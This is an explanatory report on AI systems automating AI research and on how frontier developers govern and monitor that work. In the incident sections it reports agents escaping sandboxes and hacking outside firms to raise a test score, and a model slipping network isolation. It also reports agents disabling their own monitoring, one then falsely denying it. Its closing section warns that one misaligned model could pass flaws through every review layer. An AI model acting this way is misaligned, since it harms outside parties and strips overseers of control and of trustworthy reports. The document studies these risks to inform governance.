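# Governing AI research loops: from company compliance to coordination between institutions and states

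## What is an AI research loop?

An AI research loop is a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the same work. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines than people can would cause an "intelligence explosion". That phrase now means a sharp AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. For most of the time since then, people carried out every step of AI research themselves, but since early 2025 leading companies have handed most of their programming and a growing share of their experimental work to their own models.

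Only a few companies can run such a loop at full scale. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing capability. The most important are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of the GPT models) and Google (through its AI division, Google DeepMind). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek trail them by some months. All of them depend on compute, the chips and processing time needed to train and run AI models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds the weights can run as many copies of the model as their compute allows. A company that has trained one competent automated researcher can therefore run thousands of copies of it.

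Much of the outside evidence on the loop comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the pace of AI progress. Governments also have testing bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

### The steps, and who does them

Each turn of the loop starts with an idea for improving a model, such as a different way of selecting its training data. Someone writes the code to try the idea, runs an experiment on a small model, and judges whether the gain is real and would hold at a larger scale. The company uses the ideas that pass to train its next model, then puts that model to work on the next round. Epoch AI divides this work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

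AI contributes most in the middle of the cycle, where the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and the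 figure does not carry over to real training runs.

To test research judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. But in a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been a good one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People still choose the problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a self-assessment from September, states that its staff set the agenda, pick out the findings worth following up and have the last word on scaling up, halting or releasing a system. Very little of what its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) produced was high-level planning. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that the staff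 behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited the core ideas mostly to humans, although one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones.

Automated AI R&D is any use of AI to do AI research and development, and all the frontier developers already do it. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human direction. No company has reached that point. Anthropic describes it as possible but not inevitable, and has said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same.

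The share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is a better measure of the distance between the two than the share of code it writes, because a person may have directed every line. At Anthropic this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has no directly comparable figure, but in September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, a ratio that counts running time and doesn't measure the value of the agents' work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour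 tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for work that agents finished alone. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so part of the increase could come from a different mix of tasks.

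A METR (2026) analysis from July estimates how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in code speeds up research. In its simplest case, research output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was one third, output doubles; if it was one half, output grows 2.8 times. The analysis concluded that the true multiplier was above 2, but others at METR disputed this. Even a correct figure for output per researcher would overstate the effect on AI progress, which also depends on compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from April 2026, guesses that labour would have to run about five times faster for progress to double.

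### Why the loop might accelerate

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each gain in speed making the next one come sooner, so a one-off doubling is not enough. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a company can deploy an improved model almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

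If AI models matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI alone could use them to do about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. It has the compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one day. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

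But research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists describe the balance between these two effects using the returns to research effort, written r. If the research workforce doubles, progress speeds up at first, then slows as ideas become harder to find. The value of r is the number of times software quality can double before the pace falls back to where it began. Under full automation, better software enlarges the workforce. If r is below 1, the workforce grows too slowly to make up for the harder problems, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the pace stays constant. If r is above 1, the workforce grows more than enough to make up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Eventually r must drop below 1, because software cannot improve without limit on fixed hardware.

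The model behind this is short. If A is software quality and E is effective research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation E grows in proportion to A, so that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, and r is simply λ divided by β.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying parameters, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The calculation starts at full automation, which has not happened. At current rates, the first doubling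 after that point would take about 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months, the fifth 1.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or some 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If λ−β were −0.2 instead of 0.39, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last and the explosion would never begin. The data do not exclude this. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew very quickly, and some of the apparent improvement in software may be due to larger machines, in which case the estimates of r are too high. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's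 main training run, bias the estimates downward. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and call for experiments. An r above 1 is the better guess on present evidence.

### What could slow it down

The calculation leaves out several constraints, and compute is probably the most important. Testing an idea takes chips. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative, a software-only explosion is not possible, however many automated researchers a company has. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove this constraint, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs by the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

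Data is a second limit. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method partly suits AI research, because an agent can change some code and measure the effect. It is mostly unsuited to biology, so an explosion could be uneven, with AI systems far ahead in digital fields and limited elsewhere by the pace of laboratory work.

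Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and these would limit the speed of the whole process. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. This is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human review already became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Finally, some steps take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a company cannot use the model until training finishes. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

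### The evidence on the pace so far

Direct tests of whether AI can do the inventive part of the work have given mixed results. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had worked on it for about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

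AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more open-ended exercise built on two unpublished papers. Agents received the papers' main research questions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model access. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first day and finished with over half of the budget for model access unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach, but the agents' logs support their verdict. Newer models have not obviously closed the gap. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

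The technologist Ramez Naam, a sceptic, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Chan and colleagues agree that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they think newer systems are probably approaching that point. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

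The answer to whether AI progress as a whole has sped up changed during 2026. In August, Epoch AI found no general speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, draws on eleven weeks inside the company, from mid-August to late October, with access to internal test scores and staff. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI. It saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had shifted several times as more data came in.

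The difference from August may exist partly because the groups could see different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are still consistent with one jump in an otherwise steady pace, but that the full set, including unreleased models, is not.

METR's finding is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to speed up. It is compatible with the failures on open-ended research because it concerns tasks with clear measures of success, and because Anthropic told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people. The evidence that AI caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence that it happened. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI linked faster progress on three of four measures to a change of method, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

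### Who gets to see it

The models behind these figures were not on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's report. Their training runs ended between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they were without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

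This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Frontier developers naturally use models this way, since a model that is good at AI research is most valuable to the people doing that research. But many of the ways outsiders learn about AI, such as public benchmarks and customers' experience, depend on a release. A company could automate a large part of its research before any of these sources showed a change. Existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what to report.

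Outsiders tend to learn about this work late and with the company's permission. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also appeared on November 5, agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, nearly four months before the review appeared. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing five days after the review that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and it based this determination on the models it expected to build.

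Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's findings, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The assessment covered only Anthropic and took place at its invitation.

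## What do AI companies' own safeguards consist of, and how have they held?

Internal compliance means the rules, reviews, monitoring and audits a company uses to check itself. For a model deployed internally, these are often the only checks. The central document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such frameworks.

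### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The first check is a capability test. OpenAI runs automated tests on any new model that might cross one of its thresholds. Where the results are unclear, it adds slower work, such as having experts try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools may bring out more later. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the panel. The board can reverse that decision.

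Anthropic puts most of its analysis into Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, staff experts draft each report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally receive the report after approval. Anthropic needs their consent only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

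For an AI research loop, the most important decision is whether to use a model inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reported that governance of this step appeared to be absent. It proposed a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal deployment, limits on which staff could use the strongest systems, and tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) before any internal use.

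Companies have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sealed-off research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployments, but the public can learn of them late because the company allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

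OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also calls for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A veto is harder to ignore than a panel's advice, although everyone who would hold one works for the company. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

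Once a model is running, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring. Its system scans the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a 30-minute target for raising an alert. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

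Incident response begins with that pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, and that it works even if the project has no off switch of its own. This is the only step in the chain where staff well below the chief executive can stop work first and explain afterwards.

An internal audit would test whether all these controls work. Internal auditors are independent of the managers they examine and report directly to the board, and most listed companies and financial firms have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Outside evaluators mostly tested particular capabilities and safeguards.

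Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and of the company's decision-making. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the audit can delay a release. Auditing decision-making costs less and stays valid longer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. Auditors report failings to the board, which has to act on them. Anthropic commissions a related review about once a year, in which an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

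The last safeguard is employees' ability to object. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives the board quarterly updates on the reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI has a similar internal policy, and its employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

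### What the companies promise if AI can automate AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI R&D is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research. For this second condition, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and concedes that it has been hard to put into practice.

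For models beyond this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, research how to defend model weights against the best-resourced attackers, and publish reports on the results with at least one outside review, but it does not promise to stop development. The plans became urgent in November, when Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold.

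An earlier, stricter version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its influence.

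Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

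OpenAI still pledges to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which its framework does not define. A model reaches this level by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. At the lower "High" level, where a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, the framework requires only stronger security.

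OpenAI's policy also lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Because the halt lasts until safeguards reach a required standard, lowering the standard could also shorten the halt. OpenAI had already dropped an earlier pledge, reported by Fortune (2025), not to release any model above "medium risk".

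*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that both of the company's tests for self-improvement would be met too late and that neither can be properly measured. It proposes halting development once a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months. It also calls for independent bodies to decide whether a threshold has been met, and says that OpenAI uses outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The two-month limit is somewhat arbitrary, as the author admits. The objection about measurement is stronger, since a company could cross a line that requires months of sustained acceleration well before it could confirm that it had done so.

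Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, sets critical capability levels for AI research. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which a corporate governance body must approve before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The company has extended this approach to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the AI research levels, according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. The April update also added lower levels intended to give earlier warning. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower levels but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement.

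OpenAI makes the strongest promise, but it applies only once AI has accelerated research fivefold. Anthropic acts at a twofold acceleration, mainly through monitoring, security work and disclosure. The baselines differ, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Even so, AI could speed up research considerably without obliging either company to stop.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known failure of these safeguards became public on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nobody had told them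 to attack either company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

The breach exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had focused on internal deployment and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. It also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models.

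The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already reached its framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which carries the same obligation to stop development. Four days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might have. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra.

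OpenAI slowed down but did not stop. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other jobs remained paused. It is debatable whether this honoured the pledge, because OpenAI had found only that Astra might be at the Critical level, and the framework lets the company decide which safeguards are enough.

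In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not announce a rewrite until eleven days after its finding about Astra, when most of the text dated back to 2023. Axios also described incidents at other frontier developers in which models escaped safeguards during testing.

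### Later failures and late disclosures

Containment failed again on September 20, when a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had begun rebuilding its research systems two months earlier to prevent this. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days.

In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Until then, the government could not investigate the breach or warn anyone who might have been affected. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

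On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI suggested the cause might be a harmless excess of persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The damage appears small, but the cases are directly relevant to research loops because an agent that does AI research often has legitimate reasons to change the company's code, and some of that code may be part of the safeguards.

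### What the record shows in the companies' favour

OpenAI found and published many of these cases itself. By mid-October it had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its August account acknowledged the gap in its earlier monitoring, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. OpenAI would probably have published less if it had wanted only to protect its reputation.

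OpenAI said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had argued in August that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

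The disclosures show that a company can detect serious failures and respond to them, but not what proportion it detects. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that publishes more incidents than its rivals has worse safeguards, or better monitoring and more candour.

### Dissent inside the companies

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

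On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni was a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

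The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The public statements do not settle who is right. Either way, safety researchers who are unsure when contact with an outside evaluator could get them fired have a reason to say less.

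Worry about the models extends well beyond those three. In August Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as the company intended. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

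The report rests on what insiders told journalists, so it is weaker evidence than a published test result, but the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would leave them available for AI research. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

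## Why can a company's own compliance not be the final safeguard?

Critics object to treating an AI company's internal checks as the final safeguard, the one that can stop an activity even when the company wants to continue, though few want companies to drop those checks. Five arguments support the objection. They rest on different premises, so answering one may not answer the others, and some also apply to outside bodies.

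### The company gains from speed while others bear much of the harm

A company keeps the revenue from building a better model first, but a serious accident would also hurt people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would.

A company can profit from a risk that leaves society worse off, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $20 billion by skipping a round of tests, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society as a whole loses. But even if a court would take everything it owned after such damage, the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so skipping the tests looks profitable.

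Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and talking of a potential $30 trillion market. Commercial pressure is probably greatest inside a research loop. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call the competitive advantages of automating scarce expertise "too valuable to forego". Stix and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all dynamic in which the leading company uses its best model to extend its lead, and may stop releasing such models so that rivals cannot benefit from them.

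Amodei answers that care can also benefit a company, and that a responsible company can start a "race to the top". His main example, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, comes from recruiting. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei has also listed choices that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accepts that the costs were substantial but argues that other considerations forced several of these choices.

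Commercial interest can favour caution, since a company wants to protect its reputation. But this works best against failures that customers notice and the company survives. It does much less to prevent a rare catastrophe, where the harm to the public can exceed anything the company stands to lose. Liability has the same weakness even where the law is strong, and British law is not strong. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability among ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards.

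### The people who judge the risk answer to those who want the launch

A company with good reason to be careful can still make careless decisions, because its managers' interests differ from its own. A manager gets credit for a launch immediately, while an accident resulting from it may never happen, or may happen after the manager has left. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or approves the main risk decisions, and most of the reviewers are employees. Test results often leave room for judgement, so a reviewer acting in good faith can still settle a close question the way senior colleagues would like.

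The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees described to the Commons committee why staff may keep quiet about risks: the company's commercial priorities, the terms of their contracts and the money they could lose by speaking up. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold for what counts as unsafe and judges whether its own models meet it. Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, but the conflict of interest is also evident in the companies' own frameworks, which set out who makes these decisions.

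A company that writes its own rules also chooses what they cover. Mowshowitz reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Companies can reply that nobody else understands their systems as well. Their staff have watched a model through months of training, and an outsider who visits for a few weeks cannot match that. Companies can also protect reviewers from pressure by giving them vetoes or a direct line to the board.

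This reply is good when the task is to measure a risk, but much weaker when it is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers may know better than anyone that a training run has a one in a thousand chance of going badly wrong, but that knowledge does not entitle them to accept the risk for everyone exposed to it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that a government accountable to Parliament should make such decisions, with researchers as advisers.

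### Outsiders cannot tell good compliance from bad

Customers, insurers and lawmakers can reward a careful company only if they can recognise one. Otherwise the company pays for its precautions but gets no more credit than a careless rival with similar documents. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so sellers of good cars cannot get a fair price.

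The policy writer Dean Ball applies the point to AI in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026). He imagines a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Investors would have no reason to believe the numbers. Ball thinks AI safety policies are in much the same position. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, an advocacy group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's new transparency law. The law obliged OpenAI to follow its own safety policy, but there was no trusted body to settle what the policy required, so people argued about it online.

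Internal deployment makes the problem worse because outsiders have almost nothing to judge when a model never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, since regulators need information to know what to investigate but could get it only by investigating. California and New York require companies to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither state requires the underlying test data or can independently verify the summaries.

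Even well-regarded testers depend on companies' willingness to give them access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute usually tests Anthropic's models before release but did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

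Companies do disclose a good deal voluntarily, including many of their own failures. But they choose what to disclose, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. A better reply is that audits could largely solve the problem. Ball proposes private organisations, overseen by the federal government, that would verify whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. An insurer might require such a check before covering a developer's legal liability. By his rough estimate, financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. (Ball discloses that he advises an AI insurance startup and holds a small stake in it.)

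If audits worked as he hopes, outsiders could tell good compliance from bad, and the argument would apply only to unaudited companies. But those audits would come from outside the company. Confirming that a company followed its policy also would not show that the policy is strict enough.

### Inside a research loop, one flaw can pass through every check

Companies rely on several layers of protection because one layer should catch what another misses. Stix and colleagues recommend this approach, which engineers compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If three independent checks each miss one flaw in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same flaws, one in ten gets through, just as it would with a single check.

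In an AI research loop, the layers of safeguards increasingly come from the same model. One copy might change the code that selects training data, a second might review the change, and a third might monitor the first for misconduct. If the model has a blind spot or a hidden goal, all three copies may share it. A faulty change could then pass review and help shape the next model, which takes over all three jobs. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors, and that people who take less part in the research could lose the expertise needed to find and fix such problems.

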